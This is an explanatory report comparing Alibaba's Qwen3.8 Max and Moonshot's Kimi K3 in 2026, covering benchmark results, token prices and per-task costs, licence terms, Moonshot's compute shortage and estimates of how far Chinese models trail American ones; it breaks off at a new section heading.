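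The missing scores don't all favor Qwen. Alibaba gave no FrontierSWE score for Sol because the official leaderboard had no result of the right kind. Moonshot had reported 71.3 for Sol in July, below Qwen's 73.5. Including that score would have tied Qwen with Sol at 14 wins each, although the two companies' figures for this test are not strictly comparable.

### Was it better than Kimi K3?

Alibaba said in August that Qwen3.8 Max narrowly beat K3 on key benchmarks (Nusca, 2026, *Is Alibaba’s Qwen3.8-Max China’s next top AI model?*). But K3 isn't in the main table, so readers have to compare Alibaba's figures with Moonshot's.

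K3 scored higher than Qwen on five of the seven tests that both companies reported. Its largest leads were in programming, at 10.9 points on DeepSWE and 7.7 on FrontierSWE. Qwen led by one point on OmniDocBench and by 0.1 points on HLE. Each company ran its own model, so differences in testing could easily explain the smaller gaps, but they are less likely to explain K3's two largest leads.

Independent results were closer and more mixed:

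| | Qwen3.8 Max | Kimi K3 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, at Qwen's launch | 56 | 57 | K3 |
| Artificial Analysis index, later in August | 58 | 60 | K3 |
| Arena front-end code | 1,667 | 1,675 | K3 |
| Arena text, place at Qwen's launch | 5th | 13th | Qwen |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 1,739 | 1,685 | Qwen |

The launch index scores and the GDPval-AA ratings are from The Decoder's *Qwen3.8 Max catches Claude Opus 4.8 but Kimi K3 still scores higher*, and the later index and front-end figures are from *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. K3's place in the text ranking comes from a weaker source, the anonymous Daily News digest *Qwen 3.8-Max Enters Top 5 in LMSYS Chatbot Arena Leaderboard*.

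K3's eight-point lead in front-end work is tiny. Under the Arena rating formula, voters should prefer K3's page about 51% of the time. Qwen's 54-point lead in professional work is more substantial. If those ratings work the same way, voters should prefer Qwen about 58% of the time.

On Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, Qwen answered about 31% of the questions correctly, compared with K3's 46%. Both gave wrong answers to about 28% of all the questions, because Qwen declined to answer more often. Its hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining when it doesn't answer correctly, was 40%. That was lower than K3's 51% but higher than the 23% of Qwen's predecessor.

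### The July preview

There is very little outside evidence about the preview, which Alibaba called second only to Fable 5. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) has no entry for it, but the log is incomplete and also lacks K3's front-end debut. It lists the finished Qwen3.8 Max as added on August 2.

Labellerr described one independent test of the preview. The models read 269 files from two real software projects and proposed designs, which reviewers checked without knowing which model had written them. K3 scored 83 out of 100 and the Qwen preview 80. All 44 of Qwen's requests to use a tool worked. Labellerr didn't name the evaluator, and its article gets K3's active-parameter count wrong, so the test is weak evidence for K3 over Qwen. It doesn't help compare Qwen with Sol or Fable 5.

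The July claim was unproven for every type of task. The August results are only indirect evidence because Alibaba had changed the model in between. However, Alibaba described the changes as improvements, so the preview was probably no better than the finished version. If the August model placed below second in a test, that is a reason to doubt the July claim too, as long as the models ahead of it were already available in July.

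### August results by type of task

Claude Opus 5 came out five days after Alibaba made its claim in July, so it would be unfair to judge the claim against that model. An August ranking should still include it.

| Type of task | Test | Qwen3.8 Max's place | Some of the models ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding images | Arena Vision | 2nd | Fable 5 |
| Customer service | τ³-Banking | 1st | None |
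| Professional work | GDPval-AA v2 | 3rd | Opus 5 and Fable 5 |
| Designing web pages | Arena front-end code | 4th | Opus 5 and K3 |
| Everyday chat | Arena Text | 5th | Fable 5 and other Claude models |
| A broad mix | Artificial Analysis index | 5th | K3 and leading closed models |

The claim held up best for images. Arena had added Opus 5 and Sol to its vision ranking in the week before Qwen arrived, and Qwen still ranked above them. It scored 1,301, 14 points behind Fable 5, a gap that implies voters would prefer Fable 5's answer just 52% of the time.

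Alibaba's own image tests were less one-sided. Qwen beat Fable 5 at operating a desktop computer and at computer-aided design, but lost at operating an Android phone, 85.3 to 88.8. Van Weelie noticed that the multimodal table compared the new model with Qwen3.7-Plus instead of Qwen3.7-Max, which made the improvement over the last generation look larger.

The customer-service test has the model deal with simulated bank customers. Qwen scored 51.3%, the best result Artificial Analysis had recorded on the test, but still failed almost half the time.

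On GDPval-AA, which tests professional work, Qwen's rating was four points below Fable 5's and more than 100 below Opus 5's. Excluding Opus 5, Qwen was second only to Fable 5, as Alibaba had claimed, and the gap between them was too small to matter. The Decoder had earlier reported that only Opus 5 was ahead of Qwen.

Daily News reported that Qwen launched with a rating of 1,496 in Arena's text ranking, 13 points behind Fable 5. A week later, Qwen was sixth with 1,497, according to Internet Info Agency's *Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Other Chinese AI Models Shine in Arena Rankings* (2026). Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 was now fourth, and places can change quickly when the top models are so close together.

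Fifth place in chat is also weak evidence of how well a model handles difficult work. In Arena (2026), the text ranking for November 22, the much older Claude Opus 4.6 was one point above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's latest flagship. Voters in everyday chats may reward a pleasant style more than the ability to finish a difficult project.

For programming, the evidence is clearly against second place. Internet Info Agency listed K3 sixth and Qwen eighth on Arena's code leaderboard on August 10. In Alibaba's own table, Qwen was behind Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and DeepSWE. On HLE, a test of expert-level questions, Qwen finished last of the four leading models, with or without tools.

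The Artificial Analysis index is the closest thing to an overall ranking. Qwen3.8 Max scored 56 on it at launch, ten points higher than Qwen3.7 Max and about level with Opus 4.8. Sol was second in July with a score about three points higher than Qwen3.8 Max's, apparently on the same version of the index, and K3 scored between them.

### Four and a half times as many turns

Qwen3.8 Max took about four and a half times as many turns per task as its predecessor to achieve its strong result for professional work on GDPval-AA. In each turn, an agent takes a step such as running a program, reads the result and decides what to do next. The Decoder reported an average of 64 turns per task for Qwen3.8 Max and 14 for Qwen3.7 Max. It gave no turn counts for K3, Fable 5 or Sol.

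The amount of text Qwen had to read grew much faster than the number of turns, by a factor of 15. The testing software sends the whole conversation back to the model at every turn, so the model reads the early parts again and again. If each turn adds the same number of tokens, $c$, the total input over $n$ turns is:

$$T = c + 2c + \dots + nc = \frac{c\,n(n+1)}{2}$$

$T$ is 105$c$ for 14 turns and 2,080$c$ for 64 turns, about 20 times as much. The real increase was smaller, perhaps because each task starts with a long set of instructions that doesn't grow, or because Qwen3.8 Max added less text per turn.

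This made Qwen more expensive to use, even though Alibaba had cut its token prices. Across the whole Artificial Analysis index, the average task cost $1.14 with Qwen, compared with $0.53 for Qwen3.7 Max and $0.86 for K3. Qwen was still cheaper than Opus 4.8, which cost $2.03.

Qwen's results on legal research changed in a similar way. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, posted results for 208 legal questions on August 12, in a thread reposted by the browser maker Tabbit. Qwen rose from 22nd to fourth place and met every requirement on 47.6% of the questions, up from 25.5%. It used 35.5 turns per question instead of 19.7, looked at more sources and took about an hour instead of 13 minutes.

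Vals AI described the new model as more persistent rather than simply smarter. Part of the gain may also have come from a test setting that doubled the maximum output length. Even so, Qwen cost $2.49 per question, compared with $9.79 for Fable 5 and $21.61 for Sol, a saving that could matter more than second place to someone who can wait an hour.

Vals AI's *Qwen 3.8 Max* lists another good legal result, first place among 23 models on its Access to Justice Benchmark.

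### Where it stood by late 2026

TechNode, citing Alibaba, reported that the September update that took first place for front-end code had an Arena rating of 1,691. Arena added Claude Fable 5.1 to the same leaderboard a day after adding the Qwen update, and GPT-6 Astra three days after that.

By November 22, Qwen3.8 Max had fallen out of the top 15 in Arena's text ranking. The top four in Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks agents on real programming work, were three Claude models and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

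Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 Max (0902)* gives the September version a score of 34 on a newer, harder index, where the median for comparable models is 44. This score can't be compared with the 56 from August because the tests are different. The September version was also slow, taking 43 minutes per task compared with a median of about 12. Alibaba had by then replaced the model with Qwen4 Max.

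## Were the Chinese models free?

On July 19, nobody outside the two companies could download either model. Both later became free to download, and most people can use them for almost anything. But running them is expensive, and large cloud companies need a separate agreement before they can sell access.

Reporters used "free" and "cheap" loosely that month. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* described Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to stay ahead of labs that "give their models away for free", and gave Kimi K3 and the Qwen preview as examples. But it also explained that K3's weights had not yet been released and that users would need a server able to run them. Fortune (2026) called Chinese models "far superior on price", and the Associated Press made a similar point in its headline, *Cheaper, open, capable* (2026). Axios reported on launch day that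 K3 might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, but added later in the article that it was "not the bargain" people expected from a Chinese model.

A model can be free to download, free to use for any purpose, or free to run. K3 has been free to download since July 27. Its files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) and take about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. A text-only version of Qwen3.8 Max followed on August 12, and at full precision it would take four and a half days to download at the same speed. Artificial Analysis lists the improved September version as proprietary, so the free download is apparently still the August model.

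### What the licences allow

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a lightly changed version of the MIT licence, a short and very permissive software licence. The one added condition required products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2". ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* still classifies that licence as permissive.

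K3's licence keeps the display rule, updated with K3's name, and adds a much stricter condition for companies that sell access to models. Moonshot AI calls this business "Model as a Service" and defines it as letting customers run or fine-tune a language model with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. An ordinary API is the main example. A company in this business with revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months must reach an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

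The $20 million threshold counts all the revenue of the company and its affiliates, no matter how little of it comes from K3. Interconnected, a newsletter on technology and China, called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. Alibaba Cloud therefore seems to need an agreement to host K3, even though its parent company owns part of Moonshot.

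The licence has no such condition for a company that uses K3 only internally or buys it through Moonshot or one of its certified partners. A bank of any size could run K3 on its own servers to check its own code. But Moonshot doesn't count a use as internal if K3's outputs reach people outside the company, so a large cloud company might need permission to let K3 write code for a product it sells.

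Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8 Max is similar but has a higher revenue threshold and covers more kinds of business. Companies that sell access to the model or build coding assistants on it need a separate licence once their revenue passes $50 million a year, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* describes the second group more broadly, as providers of AI work assistants.

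| | Kimi K2 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8 Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must very large products show the model's name? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| When do sellers of model access need an agreement? | Never | Above $20 million in revenue over 12 months | Above $50 million a year |
| When do makers of coding assistants need one? | Never | Only if they or an affiliate also sell model access, above the same limit | Above $50 million a year |

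The limits don't affect most businesses, researchers or hobbyists. They do mean that neither model is open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition.

Alibaba also released a much smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, that comes closer to being free in every sense. It has the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which sets no revenue limits. At 4 bits each, its 27 billion parameters take up about 13.5 gigabytes, small enough for a good laptop, so the main running costs are the computer and its electricity. The model scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, when Qwen3.8 Max scored 58.

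### Prices per million tokens

Most customers have no reason to download either large model, because they can pay a host for each token. Hosts charge more for output, the text a model writes, than for input, the text it reads. They give a large discount on cached input, which is text the model recently processed and the host kept for reuse.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
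| Qwen3.8 Max, August | $2.00 | $0.25 | $6.00 |
| Kimi K3, July | $3.00 | $0.30 | $15.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from August 21 | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |

K3's prices come from Moonshot AI's *Flagship Model Kimi K3 Pricing*, and Sol's from *GPT-5.6 API pricing changes*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. The Fable 5 row uses the Fable 5.1 prices of $10 and $50 from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, on the assumption that the original Fable 5 cost the same and had the usual 90% discount on cached input.

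At these prices, K3 was cheaper than the two leading American models. Its output price was half of Sol's July price and less than a third of Fable 5's. But it was nearly four times the price of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.6, which had cost $4 per million output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis.

Alibaba's launch discount made Qwen look even cheaper in July. Subscribers paid 10% of the standard rate for the preview by day, and reportedly 2% at night. If the standard rate was the same as in August, a million output tokens cost 60 cents by day and 12 cents at night. The offer was temporary and limited to people using particular tools, so it's a poor guide to what a business would pay to build on the model.

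American companies also cut their prices soon afterwards. On July 30, OpenAI reduced the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of its three models, by 80% to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output. That made Luna five to ten times cheaper than Qwen3.8 Max, but it was also less capable. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) linked the cuts partly to pressure from Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI instead described a cycle in which its staff use better models to make the next ones cheaper to run. Both could be true, but OpenAI did not cut Sol's price until August 21, and that cut was promotional.

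### What one long task costs

A price per token doesn't tell a customer what a finished piece of work will cost. That also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and an agent reads the same conversation again at every turn. The cost of a task is:

$$C = p_{\text{new}}N + p_{\text{cached}}R + p_{\text{out}}O$$

- $N$ is the number of new input tokens, such as files and test results.
- $R$ is the number of tokens the model reads again from earlier turns.
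- $O$ is the number of tokens the model writes.
- Each $p$ is the price of that kind of token.

Suppose that a model works on a program for 50 turns. At each turn it reads 4,000 new tokens and writes 1,000, and at the next turn it reads everything so far again at the cached price. That adds up to 200,000 new input tokens, 50,000 output tokens and about 6.1 million repeated ones. At the July prices for the American models and K3, and the August price for Qwen, the task costs:

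| Model | New input | Repeated input | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | $0.40 | $1.53 | $0.30 | $2.23 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.60 | $1.84 | $0.75 | $3.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.00 | $3.06 | $1.50 | $5.56 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $2.00 | $6.13 | $2.50 | $10.63 |

K3 costs 43% less than Sol when both take the same number of turns, but K3 tends to take more. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis found that K3 averaged 83 turns, Fable 5 averaged 67 and Sol averaged 50. With those averages, the cost of the same example rises to $7.35 for K3 and $17.09 for Fable 5, and stays at $5.56 for Sol. K3 is then 32% more expensive than Sol, but still less than half the price of Fable 5.

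The repeated reading causes most of this change. If Sol took 50 turns, K3 would lose its price advantage over it at about 70 turns, and Qwen at about 84. Qwen's turn count on AA-Briefcase isn't public, but Qwen averaged 64 turns on GDPval-AA.

K3 cost $10.57 per task on AA-Briefcase, about ten times as much as K2.6 and more than Claude Opus 4.8. It generated an average of 120,000 tokens per task, which cost only $1.80. Nearly all of the other $8.77 must have been for input, so a buyer who compared only output prices would have missed most of the cost. K3 also took 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

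Most tasks in the broader Artificial Analysis index are much cheaper. In July, Artificial Analysis put the average cost per task at $0.94 for K3, $1.04 for Sol and $2.75 for Fable 5. K3 was only 10% cheaper than Sol, although its token prices were 40% to 50% lower. OpenAI's August discount probably removed that advantage. If Sol's token use stayed the same, a cut of at least 20% in every price would bring its cost per task to $0.83 or less, compared with $0.86 for K3 and $1.14 for Qwen in August.

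Customers can also lower a model's reasoning effort to save money. On a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis found that Sol cost $0.26 per task at its low setting and K3 cost $1.15. The two settings may not give equally good answers, but a customer with simple tasks might well find the American model cheaper.

Other Chinese models better fit the reputation for very low prices. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per index task in July, about 1/69 as much as Fable 5, and GLM-5.2 cost $0.32. K3 cost about a third as much as Fable 5. Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for routine work. That is believable for DeepSeek but not for K3.

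### Running the weights on your own hardware

Someone who downloads K3 pays nothing per token but has to pay for hardware. The weights alone need six Nvidia B300 chips, and Moonshot recommends at least 64. Software is less of an obstacle. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists vLLM, SGLang and TokenSpeed as recommended programs for running K3, and Qwen recommends the same three.

As a rough illustration, if a B300 rented for $5 an hour, a server with eight of them would cost about $29,000 a month, and a group of 64 about $230,000. The 50-turn task above costs $3.19 on Moonshot's API, so the eight-chip server would have to do about 300 such tasks a day to save money, and the larger group about 2,400. This estimate leaves out the engineers' pay and assumes that the chips could handle the work. The rent is also due whether or not anyone is using the model.

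Cloud companies, AI developers and some very large businesses can afford this. It could also make sense for a hospital or government department that can't send its data to anyone else. For most organizations, the benefit of open weights is that they can choose a host that charges less or one that promises not to keep their data.

Outside hosts can charge less for a model than its developer does. According to The Economist, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for V4 Flash, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18, or 36% less. K3's licence may limit such discounts, because most hosts have to negotiate with Moonshot first. Moonshot could charge them a fee, refuse a host that planned to undercut it, or approve everyone. The published licence doesn't set terms for these agreements.

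A cheaper host may also give worse answers, for example because it rounds the weights more coarsely to save memory. In August, Artificial Analysis started an index that measures how much of an open model's accuracy each host preserves.

Owning a copy does protect a user from some decisions by the maker. Moonshot AI announced in *Model Pricing* that it planned to retire all its K2 models from its API by the end of December 2026. API customers have to switch, but anyone with K2's weights can keep using them. People who already had the files could also still run them if China's government restricted foreign downloads, which it was reportedly considering in July.

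### Moonshot runs out of chips

Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions on July 19, three days after K3's launch and the same day Alibaba announced its preview. Requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded the company's forecasts and brought its computers close to their limits, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (Jul. 20)* (2026). Moonshot reserved its capacity for existing subscribers and planned to reopen subscriptions gradually as it added capacity. The company acknowledged the strain on its GPUs in a post quoted in PYMNTS's *Moonshot Halts New Kimi K3 Subscriptions as Demand Overwhelms Compute*.

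The pause applied to new retail users. Moonshot sells its API separately, so developers could probably still pay by the token. But a member of the public who read that day about free Chinese models might have been unable to download K3 or even buy a subscription.

Caixin's *Kimi K3 Demand Surge Forces Moonshot AI to Pause Sign-Ups* (2026) treated the shortage as a sign of rapid adoption. The shortage also showed how little spare hardware Moonshot had. Outsiders don't know Moonshot's user numbers or the size of its computer clusters, so they can't tell how much of the shortage came from unusually high demand and how much from low capacity.

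### Why give the weights away?

The shortage helps explain why Moonshot would publish a model it also sells. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution argued in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* that open weights let a company use computing capacity that others have already paid for. If companies such as Databricks host K3 on their own chips, more people can use it than Moonshot could serve alone. Chan thought American limits on chip sales to China made this strategy more attractive but didn't fully explain it, since Meta had popularized open-weight models in 2023 without facing such limits.

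Wide use can also help a young company. Developers who have built software around K3 may choose the company's next model, and some will pay for Moonshot's API because they trust the maker to run the model properly. Moonshot can still sell subscriptions.

Moonshot pays to train the model and a rival host doesn't, so the host can charge less and still make a profit, as DeepSeek's example suggests. Widespread use then brings little money to Moonshot, which has to pay for the next training run. K3's new licence looks like Moonshot's answer to this problem. Under it, people who were unlikely to pay much get the model free, while companies that could take Moonshot's customers have to make a deal. That seems a sensible compromise, but its success depends on how many hosts sign and what they pay, and Moonshot has published neither.

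Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, objected more broadly, arguing on X that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called a dystopian hellscape. OpenAI earns money from closed models, so it has an interest in the question, though it also publishes some open ones.

Alibaba has less need to earn money from the model because it also rents out servers. It kept some features for the hosted version. Alibaba Cloud expected its model and application services to pass 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in annual recurring revenue in the June quarter. This shows that Alibaba had a real business to protect, but not that releasing open weights makes money, because its best models were closed throughout that quarter.

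### How many people used them?

Chinese models were already popular with developers before either launch. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account. In May, its customers used about as many tokens from the top Chinese labs as from the top American ones, according to The Economist. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese ones tripled, to about 1.8 times the American total.

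Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that open-weight models from five Chinese companies, Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, held the top five places on OpenRouter in the week of K3's launch. Moonshot and Alibaba weren't among them, so the ranking is evidence of demand for cheap open models in general, not for K3 or Qwen3.8 Max.

Token counts also make cheap models look more important commercially than they are. If the American models cost five times as much per token as the Chinese ones, they would still have brought in nearly three times as much money in June. Large businesses often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud company, and OpenRouter's figures leave out those purchases.

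Downloads are even harder to interpret. Alibaba counts more than 3 billion downloads of over 460 Qwen models on Hugging Face and ModelScope, two sites for sharing models, but Qwen's Hugging Face page for the 2.4-trillion-parameter version showed 978 downloads in a month. A low count is expected for a model that so few people can run, and a single download by a cloud company could serve thousands of customers. The count suggests that most people who use the largest open models will pay someone else to run them.

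## Had the US lead disappeared?

The lead had shrunk but not disappeared. In July, Kimi K3 beat the best public American models at some tasks but trailed them overall. Estimates of how far behind it was range from about six weeks to about six months, mostly because they rely on different tests. In December, the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind.

### The verdicts in July

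On launch day, Axios wrote that the American lead was "shrinking by the month". Soon afterwards, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said the lead was gone. Its evidence was K3's first place for front-end code on Arena, its higher rank than Claude Opus 4.8 for text, and a price 40% lower than Opus 4.8's. Before K3, American officials and AI companies had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind.

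Both rankings are based on people's votes, and Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model. Axios acknowledged that newer American models were coming, and one of them, Claude Opus 5, came out eight days after K3. Axios argued more convincingly that China had shown it could close a gap quickly, even if American companies pulled ahead again.

*Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) cited analysts who thought K3 could narrow the gap to "weeks". Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, had titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI". An Indian technology executive told NDTV that the gap between open and closed models was "collapsing exponentially", from ten months to four, which would still leave closed models ahead.

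Newsday (2026) reported that the technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the panic over DeepSeek in 2025. Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI, rejected the comparison with DeepSeek's R1. He thought K3 was very good but roughly where he would have expected a Chinese model to be by then, according to *On Kimi K3* by the newsletter writer thezvi.

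Coverage of Qwen3.8 Max was more sceptical from the start. The headline on Constantin's article said that Alibaba "has shown no proof" of its claim to second place, and Alibaba showed none until August. The preview therefore added little evidence that the US lead had disappeared.

Chinese coverage was enthusiastic. Xinhua, the state news agency, said in a headline that China was reshaping the global AI landscape. The South China Morning Post's editorial *US aims to dominate AI but China’s open-source approach is unstoppable* (2026) called K3 and Qwen a "one-two punch". The editorial disclosed that Alibaba owns the newspaper. It accepted Qwen's strength before Alibaba had published any scores, but still ranked both models below the most advanced American ones.

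People with very different aims could use the idea that China had caught up. A Bloomberg columnist thought it might be a "gift" to American AI companies that wanted less regulation, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026). Fortune thought it could lead to policies that loosened controls on American companies or took tougher action against Chinese ones.

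### Three ways to measure a lead

K3 came out 37 days after Claude Fable 5 but scored lower on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, with 57.1 to Fable 5's 59.9. Moonshot had still not matched Fable 5, so the 37 days do not measure how far behind China was. The interval would have been the same if K3 had been a much worse model, and it would have been only seven days if measured from the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also scored higher than K3.

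A better method is to start from the Chinese model's score and find out when an American model first reached it. A blogger who writes as scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. Opus 4.8, which came out 49 days before K3, scored 55.7. K3's score is between those of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so its gap should be between 49 and 37 days. Assuming steady progress between the two American launches gives a single figure:

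$$L = d_F + \frac{s_F - s_K}{s_F - s_O}\,(d_O - d_F) = 37 + \frac{59.9 - 57.1}{59.9 - 55.7}\times 12 = 45$$

- $L$ is the estimated gap in days.
- $d_F$ and $d_O$ are the days from the launches of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 to K3's.
- $s_F$, $s_O$ and $s_K$ are the index scores of Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and K3.

This is about a month and a half. A forward-looking gap instead measures how long the follower takes to reach the leader's current level. For Fable 5, that gap was at most 136 days, because Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had passed it by October 23. Another Chinese model may have done so earlier.

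The second way to measure a lead is to compare scores on a single date. On the July index, K3 was 2.8 points behind Fable 5. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that K3.1 Pro scored 55 when it came out in October, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google. Comparing scores is simple, but a three-point gap may represent weeks of work or many months. Artificial Analysis had also changed the index by October, so the two gaps are not comparable.

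The third is to compare Chinese models with American ones that the public can't use. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from February 24, and the company announced it on April 7 for selected partners only. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure from Epoch AI, the blogger scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's score at 161 and K3's at about 155.5. Based on past trends, scaling01 expected a Chinese model to reach 161 around March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

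That forecast now looks too slow. K3.1 Pro was level with Claude Fable 5.1 on another index, and Fable 5.1 scored 166 on Epoch's, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). If K3.1 Pro did about as well on Epoch's index, it reached the level of Mythos Preview more than four months earlier than forecast. It may not have done as well, because K3 had done worse on Epoch's index than on Artificial Analysis's.

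Outsiders rarely know what unreleased models companies have. Chinese companies have them too, so comparing an unreleased American model with a public Chinese one makes the American lead look larger than it is.

### Estimates from April to December

Axios's figure for DeepSeek came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing centre. In April, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks and concluded that it was about eight months behind. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only about two months.

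The choice of tests explains much of the difference. V4 Pro scored 90% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It trailed by much more on a partly secret test of abstract reasoning (46% to 79%) and a private test of translating programs into other programming languages (44% to 78%). Developers can't easily prepare a model for questions they haven't seen. CAISI is part of the US government, so it isn't neutral, but it chose its tests in advance. It also reproduced DeepSeek's science score, which makes a faulty set-up less likely.

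CAISI combined the results using a method from school testing, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The formula has the same form as Arena's, with a task's difficulty in place of the second model's rating. CAISI gave V4 Pro a capability score of 800 and GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

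Other estimates from before K3 were mostly lower. In May, Epoch AI (2026) found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. A separate Epoch series, which covers only Chinese models but goes back to 2023, has an average gap of seven months and a range of four to 14. The UK's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months for open models on cybersecurity tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

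After K3 came out, scaling01 used preliminary scores on Epoch's index to calculate a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months, about three times the figure from the Artificial Analysis index. In thezvi's judgement, K3 was at least four months behind and most likely about six.

On July 23, the British and American governments published the results of a joint test, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 got through 17 of the 32 steps on average, while the best American models got through 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best models completed it in six and seven. In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The best American models gained the ability to run any code they chose in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did.

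The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so those models could do more than they would for an ordinary customer. The institutes didn't express the gap in months.

Later in the year, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the gap for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, not for a Kimi or Qwen model. The most recent figure comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale designed for comparing models over time.

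| 2026 | Estimate by | Model or group | Gap | Type of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | Five fields, including science and coding |
| May | Epoch AI | Best open-weight models | 4 months on average | General index |
| July | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months | Cybersecurity |
| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | about 1.5 months | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index |
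| July | scaling01 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Epoch's general index |
| July | thezvi | Kimi K3 | at least 4, probably 6 months | Overall judgement |
| September | Mozilla | Chinese open-weight models | 4 months | Several benchmarks |
| October | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Cybersecurity |
| December | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | about 3 months | Artificial Analysis Progress Index |

### Why the estimates differ

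The estimates for K3, all from the same month, differ by a factor of about four, mainly because they use different tests. Agent tasks and short programming problems, which K3 is good at, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to scaling01. Epoch's index accounts for each test's difficulty. K3's preliminary score on it included FrontierMath, where K3 was still behind the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro.

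Even two indexes from the same evaluator give different gaps. Raschka counts from the first day a public closed model matched or beat an open model's score. On the Progress Index, the gap for K3 was 84 days when it launched and 95 days when its weights came out. On the July Intelligence Index, where Fable 5 was the first public model to reach K3's score, the gap was 37 days.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so a single set can't fairly compare models from several years. If nearly all new models get almost full marks on a test, the test can't measure the gaps between them.

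The estimated gap also depends on the date of the estimate. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4, when Moonshot published its weights, and 93 days behind on December 3. The gap grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops suddenly. An estimate made on launch day is therefore likely to make the Chinese company look closer than it usually is.

Some estimates cover open-weight models from any country. They leave out closed Chinese models such as Qwen3.7-Max and include open American ones such as Amazon's Ergo, which was 177 days behind on December 3.

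The fall from eight months in April to three in December overstates how quickly China caught up, because the two figures come from different tests. K3 was probably three to six months behind the US in general ability in July. It was level or ahead in web design and further behind in advanced mathematics. The joint government test also points to a large gap in hacking.

There is no sign that American progress stopped. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November. They also reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power added since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That share gives American companies more capacity to train large models and serve customers, whatever the current gap between the best models.

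### Did Moonshot copy American models?

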